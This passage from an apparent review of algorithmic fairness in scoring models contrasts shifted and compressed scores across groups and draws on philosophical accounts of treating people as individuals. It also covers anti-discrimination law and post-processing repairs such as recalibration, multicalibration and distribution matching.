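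Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive appears whenever a model of this type puts people who differ in merit in the same cell. They also prove that for any such model, there is a more complex one that is at least as good at every admission rate and, at some rate, admits both better applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group. They describe the process as constructing stereotypes from the data. The proofs cover models made of such cells, including decision trees, but not every way of making a model easier to understand.

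A field experiment by Agan and Starr fits the argument. After some places banned employers from asking applicants about criminal records, the racial gap in callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers used race to guess who had a record once they could no longer ask.

Simplification can affect a small group more than a large one. Developers usually stop a decision tree from splitting when too few cases would be left in a cell, so that it doesn't learn from chance patterns. Suppose each cell needs at least 100 training cases, and the tree has already separated the two groups. If group A has 4,000 cases, it can have up to 40 different scores, while group B, with 200 cases, can have only two. If group B has only 150 cases, everyone in it gets the same score, which produces the flat model even though nobody chose to ignore the differences within the group.

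### People who interpret evidence through the group

Many models learn from ratings by people who know which group each individual belongs to. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, tested whether this knowledge changes how people perceive evidence about an individual. They recruited 241 people online and had each estimate a number for 75 fictitious individuals. The numbers averaged 40 in a green group and 60 in an orange group, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Participants saw these distributions on the screen throughout.

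In the main version, participants learned the individual's group and then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots equaled the individual's number, but participants didn't have time to count them. They saw the right answer after every estimate, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20. The groups were abstract, so real prejudice could not affect the estimates.

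| | Average error, green group | Average error, orange group |
|---|---|---|
| Group shown before the dots | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Dots shown before the group | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Only one group in the whole experiment | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Group never shown | −0.3 | −0.1 |

These figures come from the second half of the experiment, so the bias persisted after dozens of rounds of feedback. Only the errors in the first row differ significantly from zero. Participants knew the two groups' averages in the first two versions, so the error seems to come from how they perceived the dots once they knew the group. Esponda and colleagues calculate that removing this error would halve the gap between estimates for equal members of the two groups, with no loss of accuracy.

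This is evidence of a bias in level, not of compression. Participants gave the group average a weight of only 0.16 to 0.20, when the best weight given the noise in their perception was 0.43 to 0.45. They relied on the individual evidence more than they should have, so their estimates varied more than the best estimates would. The experiment suggests that raters who learn the group first can produce labels at the wrong level, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for real groups and real documents.

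### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a group's scores are too narrow, the auditor can train a new predictor on some of that group's cases, using every recorded feature, and test it on the rest. Suppose that the bank's only evidence on group B is a payment record, which correctly shows whether a person is in the better or worse half of the group 75% of the time. The best possible scores are then 0.6 for a good record and 0.4 for a bad one. The average squared gap between score and outcome is 0.24, the same as for the compressed model, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models. But a new predictor would reduce the gap to 0.20 for the compressed model, while the gap for the model limited to payment records would stay at 0.24.

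If the new predictor does no better, the auditor can look for the missing information elsewhere. The bank could collect further evidence, such as bank statements, on a sample of group B. If the scores then spread out and become more accurate, the original evidence was too poor. A wider spread alone would not show this, because adding random noise would also spread the scores out.

| Why the group's scores are narrow | Does a predictor trained on the group do better? | What restores the spread |
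|---|---|---|
| The model squeezes or ignores evidence it has | Yes | The group's own predictor |
| The recorded features say little about the group | No | Better features |
| The group has too few training cases | Hardly | More cases |
| Many of the group's labels are wrong | No | Corrected labels |
| The members really are alike | No | Nothing |

To check whether the group has too few cases, the auditor can train on half of them. If accuracy drops, more cases would probably help. Wrong labels are harder to detect, because a new predictor will also learn from them and seem perfectly calibrated, even with better features. The auditor should therefore verify a sample of the labels first.

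Errors of level need different checks, because a predictor trained on the group's own data learns the same wrong level. If the labels come from people, the auditor can have new raters judge a sample without knowing the group, as far as the material allows. If the outcome is a proxy, such as traffic tickets, the auditor can compare the scores with the outcome that matters, such as accidents. For text, the auditor can compare how often comments about the group are toxic in the training data with how often they are toxic among the comments the classifier scores in use.

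Measuring a gap in decisions can't replace these checks, because a gap can have more than one cause. Patty and Penn describe a test that identifies some people as clearly qualified or clearly unqualified and gives everyone else an unclear result. The people hired from one group can turn out qualified less often than those hired from the other, either because the groups have different shares of qualified people or because the test is less precise for one group. Checking the scores distinguishes these causes. If the shares differ, people with an unclear result get a different score in each group. If the precision differs, they get the same score in both groups, but more people in the group with the less precise test receive it.

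## When a measured pattern counts as unfair

A gap in level or a lack of spread is a fact about scores. To call it unfair, an auditor also needs a view of what people are owed. Philosophers and courts have developed several such views, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same scores.

### Worse than others, or worse than one is owed

The philosopher Joel Feinberg divided claims of justice into comparative and non-comparative ones. A comparative complaint depends on how other people fare, as when a worker earns less than a colleague for the same work. An innocent person convicted of a crime has a non-comparative complaint, because the conviction is unjust even if the court convicts every other innocent person too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sorts complaints about algorithms in this way, though it notes that some people would call only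 the comparative ones a matter of fairness.

The running example shows that unequal treatment doesn't simply correspond to comparative complaints, or stereotypical judgement to non-comparative ones. The table lists the complaints open to a member of group B whose true probability of repaying is 0.8. The last row is the earlier case in which the bank's only evidence on group B is an unreliable payment record, and this applicant's record is good.

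| Model | Score | Lower than an equal in group A? | About the same as much weaker members of group B? | Lower than the bank's evidence supports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.65 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same shift in both groups | 0.65 | No | No | Yes |
| Compressed | 0.53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 for everyone in both groups | 0.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best scores from a poor record | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |

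Unequal treatment gives the applicant a comparative complaint. It also gives them a non-comparative one, because 0.65 is too low whatever anyone else gets. If the bank shifted group A's scores too, only the non-comparative complaint would remain. Stereotypical judgement also supports both complaints, but the comparative one has two versions. The applicant can point to an equally creditworthy applicant in group A who scored 0.80, or to a bad risk in group B who scored almost the same.

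The compressed model can also be unfair to people in group A, because a bad credit risk in group A may be denied a loan that an equally bad risk in group B receives.

The complaint about weaker members of one's own group assumes that different cases should get different scores. Benjamin Eva defends a similar rule for groups, under which average scores must reflect any real difference in base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags are scanned even though some passengers pose a higher risk, and most people consider this fair. Treating people identically therefore wrongs someone only if they were owed a judgement about themselves. Loan applicants are plausibly owed one, because the bank claims to be assessing them.

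### The claim to be treated as an individual

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2020) separates two senses of judging people as individuals. In the thin sense, it means making fine-grained decisions. A town that tests each dog for aggression, instead of banning certain breeds, treats dogs as individuals in this sense. In the thick sense, it means showing a kind of respect owed to people but not to dogs. The spread ratio, the slope and the AUC can measure only the thin sense.

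For Eidelson, the thick sense is about autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives through their choices. Anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of that person's choices. They also must not predict the person's choices in a way that disparages the person's ability to choose. Someone who has clearly been rehabilitated but is turned down for a job because of an old conviction can complain of disrespect as well as inaccuracy.

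Critics object that all judgement relies on generalisation. A good credit file, for example, supports a prediction only because people with similar files tended to repay. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* accepts that perfectly individualised assessment is logically impossible, but adds that people can still object to *needlessly* coarse generalisations. For example, a fire service that excludes women as too weak could give every applicant a fitness test instead.

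Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen builds this point into his definition of treating someone as an individual, which is to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". Beeghly (2018) quotes and tests this definition in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*. Eidelson (2013) also argues, in *Treating People as Individuals*, that the requirement to treat people as individuals doesn't rule out inductive generalisation.

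Suppose the bank has detailed payment records for everyone in group B but uses the flat model anyway. The bank fails Lippert-Rasmussen's test because it ignores relevant information, and it fails Eidelson's because that information reflects people's choices. The two tests can give different results when the ignored evidence has nothing to do with choice. A health insurer that gave everyone in a group the same score and ignored an inherited condition would fail Lippert-Rasmussen's test, but wouldn't necessarily disrespect anyone's choices.

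The compressed model is a harder case for Lippert-Rasmussen. It ranks everyone in group B correctly, so all the evidence has informed its scores, and it meets his condition on a literal reading. But it gives the evidence only a tenth of its proper weight. Eidelson's requirement that evidence get *reasonable* weight handles this case better, and the slope of score on evidence measures that weight.

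Narrow scores that are the best response to noisy evidence pass both tests, however low their spread ratio. But whether they pass depends on what evidence counts as reasonably available. If a bank could have bought better records for a few dollars before refusing a large loan, it can't easily defend its scores by saying its evidence was noisy.

Neither account requires a model to ignore group membership. Eidelson argues that if bias distorts the usual indicators of merit, an evaluator may have to consider race to understand what an applicant has achieved. Similarly, in the earlier example of rent payments, a credit model that can't tell the groups apart may undervalue a record that people in group B worked to build.

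### Is a failure to individualise enough for a wrong?

Beeghly thinks stereotyping isn't always wrong. In one of her examples, a child lost in a supermarket sees someone in a uniform and expects help. The child judges a stranger entirely by apparent group membership but does nothing wrong, so a theory that condemned all such judgements would be absurd.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids this problem, but Beeghly points out that it also applies to objects. Under this definition, someone who ignores relevant information about a cup fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody objects to that. The definition doesn't explain why the same failure is objectionable when it concerns people, so it needs a further principle, such as respect for persons.

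Beeghly's other main example is a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks of the protesters as "degenerate pedophiles". He can't get off to learn about them, and he grew up in a sect that kept better information from him. He may therefore satisfy both Lippert-Rasmussen's definition and Eidelson's conditions, but his thought is still wrong. She concludes that the complaint about individuality covers only some wrongful stereotyping and always depends on other moral objections.

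So neither the flat model nor the narrow scores of a bank with poor evidence can be judged on their spread alone. If a factory scored every cup from one supplier at 0.5, the distribution would look the same as group B's under the flat model. The bank's model differs because good applicants lose loans and the bank presents the score as a judgement of each person.

Even the best use of poor evidence can be unfair for another reason. David Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for the difficulty disadvantaged people have in showing that they are good risks. For example, living in a poor neighborhood predicts default, so a reliable borrower who lives in one has trouble proving their reliability. An auditor could apply a test proposed by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for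 that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Under this test, a bank that makes perfect use of a poor-quality payment record still has to consider whether it could get a better one.

The test refers to *disadvantaged* groups because unequal treatment matters more when it is widespread. *Relative notions of fairness* observes that we might just call one employer irrational for rejecting left-handed applicants, but if employers, schools and banks all did so, handedness would determine people's place in society and would deserve special concern. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary error against an individual also becomes a moral concern when it shuts that person out everywhere, as can happen when every lender uses the same model. If every lender used the compressed model with a threshold of 0.55, nobody in group B could borrow.

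### Can group statistics show that a person was wronged?

Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups as a requirement of fairness. Without it, the same score would indicate different risks in different groups, which he thinks amounts to treating individuals differently because of their group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that neither calibration nor any other group statistic can show whether individuals are treated this way, because everyone belongs to many groups.

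In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds turn out positive, compared with 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. So Emily's score is accurate if we think of her as white or as 20 years old, but too high if we think of her as a woman. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Calibration doesn't determine which group gives the right probability for Emily, and testing more groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because an imperfect one always fails for the group made up of the people it gets wrong.

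Hu argues that even if we somehow knew Emily's score was too high, the statistics wouldn't show that it was too high *because* she is a woman. The algorithm scored a person with many features, and her sex is only one of them. To identify the reason, we need other facts, such as that the model uses sex as an input, or that it learned patterns from a majority that don't hold for a small group.

The same objection applies to gaps in level and spread. If everyone in group B lives in one postal code, the compressed model might be compressing the scores of everyone who lives there, whatever their group.

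Defenders of score audits can reply that an audit provides evidence of unfairness but doesn't prove it. Hellman takes this position on error rates, holding that a difference between groups suggests unfairness without establishing it. Hu also allows for this, noting that people who use calibration as a diagnostic can keep doing so.

A stronger reply is that audits can use matched pairs instead of group statistics. Under the shifted model, *each* person in group B would score 0.15 higher as a member of group A. That describes an individual and the cause of their score. The reply works only if it makes sense to change a person's group and nothing else. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt this because social groups are partly made up of the features that go with them. If society steers men towards math, for instance, studying math is part of what it means to be male. Naftali Weinberger answers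 that a test can focus on *signals* of race or sex, such as a name. That seems right for most audits, but the result then shows only the effect of the signal.

The last reply is that a regulator may not need to know which individuals the model harmed. If group B's average score is 0.15 below its repayment rate, the model must have scored some members too low, which can justify changing the model. Compensating a particular applicant requires evidence that the model harmed that applicant.

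Hu's argument does count against audits that stop at an average. Eva describes an insurer that scores drivers by credit rating alone:

| Drivers | Actual accident risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

When each row has the same number of drivers, young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu disagrees, because credit rating does not predict risk among young drivers, yet it doubles the score of half of them. By Eva's standard, the compressed model would also be fair to group B because the group's average score is right, even though the applicant who should have scored 0.80 gets the wrong score.

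Auditors also have to choose which groups to check. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves that removing a bias between groups can make it impossible to remove the same bias when the population is divided differently. Scores can also be fair by race and by gender but unfair to Black women. Stewart thinks the choice of groups should depend on past discrimination and on who is deprived now, so it can't come from the data alone.

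### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two forms of discrimination that American law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, such as a race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice substantially harms such a group, even if nobody intended it.

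Whether a pattern counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact under the law depends on how the model produces its scores, not on which of the two biases it shows. Either pattern could be disparate treatment if the model uses sex as an input to lower women's scores or narrow their range. If the same pattern comes from faulty labels or postal codes, it is more likely to be disparate impact, but only if it affects who gets selected.

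Leaving out the group label doesn't always settle which category applies. Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers to accept two groups at equal rates without giving them group labels at the time of use. In 71 of 72 experiments, they could predict a person's group more accurately from the network's internal state when they enforced equal rates more strongly. These machine-learning researchers argue that such networks infer the group and treat its members differently, which would be disparate treatment, though their argument is not a court ruling.

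The leading case on accurate group averages is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required women to pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although nobody disputed that average, the Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment. The Court reasoned that the law protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

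The pension plan resembled the flat model because it charged every woman the same rate, and that rate was correct on average. But *Manhart* doesn't establish a general right to individual assessment. The department could comply by charging everyone the same rate, which is even coarser. If a pension cost $115 for the average woman and $100 for the average man, a single price of $107.50 would be too low for the average woman and too high for the average man. A scheme can therefore satisfy *Manhart* and fail calibration within each sex.

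*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) dealt with another kind of stereotyping. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm. Partners called her "macho" and suggested charm school, and one told her to dress and walk more femininely. The Supreme Court accepted that such remarks could show sex discrimination. It allowed employers to escape liability by proving they would have made the same decision anyway, a defence Congress narrowed in 1991.

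The partners noticed what set Hopkins apart from other women and marked her down for it. In a scoring model, this would appear as a penalty for assertiveness that applied only to women. An auditor could find it by comparing how scores change with assertiveness for women and for men. Comparing the spread of scores might miss it, because women's scores could vary as much as men's.

The European Union reached a result similar to *Manhart* for insurance. A 2004 directive banned insurers from using sex to set individual premiums, but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012. Without disputing the data, the court found that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. Insurers can still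 use other features that predict risk, such as the size of a car's engine, even if those features differ between men and women.

### The four-fifths rule

Disparate-impact cases usually begin with selection rates. Under US guidelines for employers from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer uses the running example's scores to choose whom to interview. Each ratio below is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's:

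| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected, shifted | Ratio | Group B selected, compressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.55 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

The compressed model passes at 0.50 and fails at the other three thresholds. At 0.30 and 0.45 it fails because group A has the *lower* rate, and at 0.55 because nobody in group B gets an interview. The shifted model passes at 0.45. An employer could therefore pass the test with either model by choosing the right threshold, without making the scores fairer.

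Like demographic parity, the rule doesn't distinguish the shifted model from correct scores for a group that really has lower probabilities. The later stages of a Title VII case can distinguish them, because the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally useful alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. If the scores are compressed, a predictor that separates good from bad candidates in group B more clearly would be useful evidence at this stage. However, the employer can't set a lower threshold for group B. Lohaus and colleagues note that a 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in employment tests, even for affirmative action.

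The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal funds. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision that Congress added in 1991. Rejected applicants can therefore sue an employer over a scoring model even if the Commission won't.

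## Correcting one bias without causing the other

The two simplest repairs are to add a constant to a group's scores and to stretch the scores about their mean. The table shows each one applied to group B's scores in the running example.

| Model | Original scores | After adding 0.15 | After stretching tenfold about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | All outside the range from 0 to 1 |
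| Compressed | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Shifted and compressed | 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 |
| Flat | 0.50 for everyone | 0.65 for everyone | 0.50 for everyone |

Adding 0.15 repairs the shifted model completely, but it leaves the shifted and compressed model compressed, so everyone in group B still gets nearly the same score. That model needs both repairs. A developer who checks only averages would think it was already fixed, because the gap in average scores disappears.

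Stretching the scores repairs the compressed model because they are still in the right order. The bank cannot repair the flat model by adjusting its scores alone. A score of 0.5 for everyone contains no information about who is the better risk, so the bank has to go back to the evidence.

### How far to stretch

To find the correction, the auditor can fit a straight line that predicts outcomes (1 for a repaid loan, 0 for a default) from the group's scores. For the compressed model, the line has a slope of 10, so the scores should be stretched tenfold. For the shifted model, it has a slope of 1 and lies 0.15 above the scores, so 0.15 should be added to each score. Precise estimates require a lot of data. Even with 400 people, the 95% interval for the slope of 10 runs from about 8 to 12.

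A narrow spread alone doesn't justify stretching scores. Suppose again that the bank's only evidence on group B is the unreliable payment record, which supports scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Their standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 0.224 for the true probabilities. Stretching the scores to match would give 0.72 and 0.28, but only 60% of the people who score 0.72 would repay. The average squared gap between score and outcome would rise from 0.240 to 0.255, which is worse than giving everyone 0.5. The fitted line prevents this error because its slope is already 1.

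The same problem arises in estimates of how much schools add to their pupils' results, which *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) discusses. For elementary schools, pulling the raw estimates towards the average cut the mean squared error by 24%. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) describes how to stretch shrunken estimates back to the true spread, without changing their order, when the spread is of interest. A lender needs accurate estimates for individual applicants, so the unstretched estimates are better.

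Climate scientists tried stretching local weather predictions in the same way. Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, objected that stretching assumes large-scale weather explains all local variation, and recommended adding random variation instead. That makes sense for simulating weather, but in lending it would mean deciding some applications by chance.

Random noise in the scores also limits how far the bank should stretch them. If the compressed model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenfold stretch would raise that noise to 0.5. Because of this noise, the fitted line would have a slope of only 1.7. Averaging 25 runs per person would cut the noise to 0.01 and raise the slope to 8.3, so the bank should reduce the noise before stretching the scores.

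### Separate thresholds

A bank can leave the scores unchanged and set a different threshold for each group. Under the shifted model, a threshold of 0.35 for group B is equivalent to 0.50 for group A, and the same difference of 0.15 applies across the whole scale.

Under the compressed model, the right difference between the two groups' thresholds depends on group A's threshold. If group A's threshold is 0.30, group B's should be 0.48, and if group A's is 0.70, group B's should be 0.52. An error of just 0.02 in group B's threshold changes the decision for a quarter of the group.

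Under the flat model, the bank can only accept everyone in group B, reject everyone in group B, or choose among them by lottery. Accepting half the group by lottery would equalize acceptance rates, but the bank would then lend to 50% of group B's repayers and 70% of group A's.

Thresholds also don't change the level or spread of the scores, so the scores remain wrong for other purposes, such as setting interest rates. A rule that differs by group can also pass a fairness test in a useless way. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) examines sufficiency, which for decisions is the same as predictive parity. Accepting everyone in one group and nobody in the other meets this condition, because neither decision covers people from both groups.

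### Matching the score distributions

Another method gives both groups the same score distribution. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, use a barycenter, which is a compromise between several distributions that minimizes the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein-2 distances to them. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the person's rank r within their own group.
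2. Look up the score at that rank in each group.
3. Average those scores, weighting each group by its share of the population.

For two groups, this gives

new score = (share of A) × (A's score at rank r) + (share of B) × (B's score at rank r)

In the running example both shares are one half, with these results:

| Model | New scores in group A | New scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.125, 0.325, 0.525, 0.725 | The same |
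| Compressed | 0.335, 0.445, 0.555, 0.665 | The same |
| Shifted and compressed | 0.26, 0.37, 0.48, 0.59 | The same |
| Flat | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | The same four scores, handed out at random |

The method removes the gaps between the groups, but it transfers half of group B's error to group A, whose scores were correct. If group B were 10% of the population, group A would take on only a tenth of the error.

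Chzhen and colleagues prove that no other scores with equal distributions are more accurate, provided the original scores are the best possible predictions. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) describes the same solution, which also starts from the best predictor. The compressed and flat models don't meet this condition. The method would also make the same change to the shifted model's scores as to correct scores for the third group, whose true probabilities are 0.15 lower.

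The flat model's result comes from how the algorithm breaks ties. It adds a tiny random number to each score, and Chzhen and colleagues suggest a size of about 0.00001. Everyone in group B is tied, so these random numbers determine all the ranks, and a difference of 0.00001 can become one of 0.3. The groups then have equal means, equal spreads and equal acceptance rates at every threshold, but group B's scores are unrelated to who will repay.

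If the auditor has good evidence that the groups are alike and that group A's scores are right, it's better to give each member of group B the score of the group A member at the same rank. This repairs every faulty model except the flat one.

### Recalibration by group

Recalibration uses outcomes to correct the scores. One method is the fitted line above. Another is isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the outcome rate observed at that score, and merges neighboring scores whenever the higher one has the lower rate. With enough data on group B, isotonic regression corrects the shifted model, the compressed model and the model with both faults, without changing group A's scores.

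Recalibration doesn't change the flat model, which is already calibrated. If group B's scores are random, recalibration gives everyone in the group about 0.5, which makes the scores more accurate but also produces the flat model. Recalibration can therefore correctly reduce the spread of a group's scores.

Isotonic regression can help even without group labels. When fitted to both groups together, it changes the compressed model's scores for group B to 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Group A's scores get slightly worse, becoming 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. This example is favorable because nobody in group A scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where all of group B's original scores lie.

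Recalibration requires correct labels. If group B's scores were already correct and the bank recalibrated them on the earlier faulty records, which show a quarter of the group's repaid loans as defaults, the recalibration would cause unequal treatment.

### Multicalibration post-processing

Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many subgroups at once, can go further because it uses features as well as scores. The original algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, looks for a subgroup and a range of scores where the average score differs from the outcome rate. It corrects those scores and repeats the search until it finds no large error. For example, everyone in group B may have a score of 0.5 even though a good payment record correctly identifies the better half. If the subgroups include people in group B with a good record, the algorithm raises their scores to 0.7 and lowers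 those of the rest of group B to 0.3.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how often this helps in practice. They used five datasets of tables, two of text and two of images, with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups in each. They compared ordinary training with simple recalibration for everyone and with two families of multicalibration algorithms, which they ran more than 45,000 times under different settings. The main measure was the calibration error in the worst subgroup:

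| Model and task | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, multicalibration did little for models that were well calibrated overall, because they were usually well calibrated in the subgroups too. It helped poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, a lot, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much with far fewer resources. Multicalibration was most useful on text and images. It also needs data that the developer could otherwise use for training, and on mortgage data, setting those examples aside lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

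On the medical visits dataset, the Hébert-Johnson algorithm produced the same accuracy, 83.5%, and the same calibration errors from all six types of model. About 83% of the cases are negative, so always predicting "negative" would be almost as accurate. This suggests that the selected version made little use of the original scores and may have given people something close to their subgroup's average, a milder form of the flat model. Accuracy at one threshold can't confirm this, but the AUC within each subgroup could. Developers should check that AUC before choosing the version with the lowest calibration error.

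The worst subgroup's error can also be partly due to chance, especially if the subgroup is small. A perfectly calibrated model that scores 25 people at 0.5 will typically miss their actual outcome rate by about 0.1. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that metrics that don't adjust for this chance error are mostly noise. It also found isotonic regression hard to beat.

Later work at Meta was more favorable to multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) trains decision trees on the features and the current score to predict the remaining errors. It then corrects the scores and repeats the process until accuracy on separate data stops improving. The user lists features such as age and country but doesn't have to define the subgroups, which many engineers at Meta had struggled to do.

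Across 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. In live tests at Meta, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, another simple recalibration method, on 24 of 27 models. Tax and colleagues say these results contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy.

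The starting point explains some of the difference. The public tests started from logistic regression, a simple model, and added trees that could use every feature again, so part of the gain probably came from a better predictor. If the original model ignored evidence about group B, a better predictor is what group B needs. Across 120 models already in use at Meta, the median calibration error fell by 54% but the median AUC rose by only 0.17%, so most of those models had little missing information to recover.

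### Better evidence on the badly measured group

If the recorded features contain little information about a group, someone has to collect more. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, calls this "affirmative information" and compares it with "affirmative action", by which she means a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group.

In her model, an applicant's ability to repay equals the score plus an independent error that the lender can't see. The score is the best prediction from financial data alone. A person's expected score follows the earlier shrinkage formula, with r as the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. It therefore lies closer to the group's mean than the person's ability does, even though the lender never sees the group.

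One of her examples has two groups with average abilities of 0 and −1, where everyone with ability above 0 would repay. Ability has a variance of 2 in each group, and the score captures half of that variance. At a strict cutoff of 1, the lender accepts 29% of the people who would repay in the higher group but only 9% in the lower group. If the score captured 80% of the variance in the lower group, the 9% would rise to 23%. At a lenient cutoff of −1, the original score gives rates of 97% and 88%, so uncertainty causes more harm when lenders are selective.

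Reich proves that when predictions are uncertain, the lower group's true positive rate can match the higher group's only if the lower group makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who would repay, or if its predictions are more accurate. Affirmative action raises the lower group's share of the people accepted, while affirmative information makes its predictions more accurate.

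She tested both on a US Census survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Of the people with at most a high school education, 89% paid, compared with 93% of those with more. The first model used only assets, debt and income. To test affirmative information, she scored the less-educated group with a new model that also used details such as household finances, food security and family structure. The average squared error for that group fell from 0.098 to 0.092. Giving everyone in the group a score of 0.89 would also produce an error of about 0.098, so the first model had hardly distinguished between people in the group.

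In a simulation of a lender, affirmative action at first raised the less-educated group's true positive rate by more than affirmative information did. But it also reduced the share of loans that borrowers repaid, and a lender that maximizes profit would respond by raising its thresholds. After that response, the two groups' rates met between their original levels, with a modest gain for the less-educated group and a loss for the more-educated group. Affirmative information left the more-educated group's rate almost unchanged. It also raised the less-educated group's rate by more than affirmative action did after the lender's response, except when defaults cost the lender little.

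Better evidence doesn't help everyone. With only the payment record, a bank with a threshold of 0.3 lends to everyone in group B. If it learned their true probabilities of repayment, it would turn down the 100 people whose probability is 0.2, about 20 of whom would have repaid. Group B's true positive rate would fall from 100% to 90%.

### Repairs that flatten the scores

Developers sometimes remove features that reveal group membership. This can correct a shift in scores, for instance when a toxicity classifier gives comments higher scores for containing the word "gay". But a feature can reveal a person's group and still contain evidence about that person. Suppose a bank uses rent payment records to score people in group B correctly, then stops using the records because mostly people in group B have them. If the bank has no other evidence about these people, they all get 0.5. The group's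 average score is the same as before, so a check for unequal treatment doesn't detect the harm.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof about simplified models also suggests how to undo such damage. The developer looks for people in the disadvantaged group who are better than their cell's average, or people in the advantaged group who are worse than their cell's average, and scores them separately from the rest of the cell.

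Training penalties can also push everyone's scores toward the same value. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), Berk, Heidari and colleagues train a model to minimize prediction error plus λ times a fairness penalty. Their individual penalty averages the squared difference in scores over pairs of people from different groups who had similar outcomes. A model that gives everyone the same score has zero penalty, and the trained model approaches such a constant score as λ grows.

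Even correct scores incur this penalty when outcomes are partly luck. In the running example, a repayer with a true probability of 0.8 and one with 0.2 had the same outcome, so the penalty counts the difference between their scores as unfair. If both groups start with correct scores, the penalty is 0.04. Shrinking all scores towards 0.5 by a factor c reduces the penalty to 0.04c² but adds 0.05(1 − c)² to the squared error. The total is smallest at

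c = 1 / (1 + 0.8λ)

Raising λ from 1 to 11 reduces the scores' spread from 56% to about 10% of its original value, so both groups end up with the compressed model's scores.

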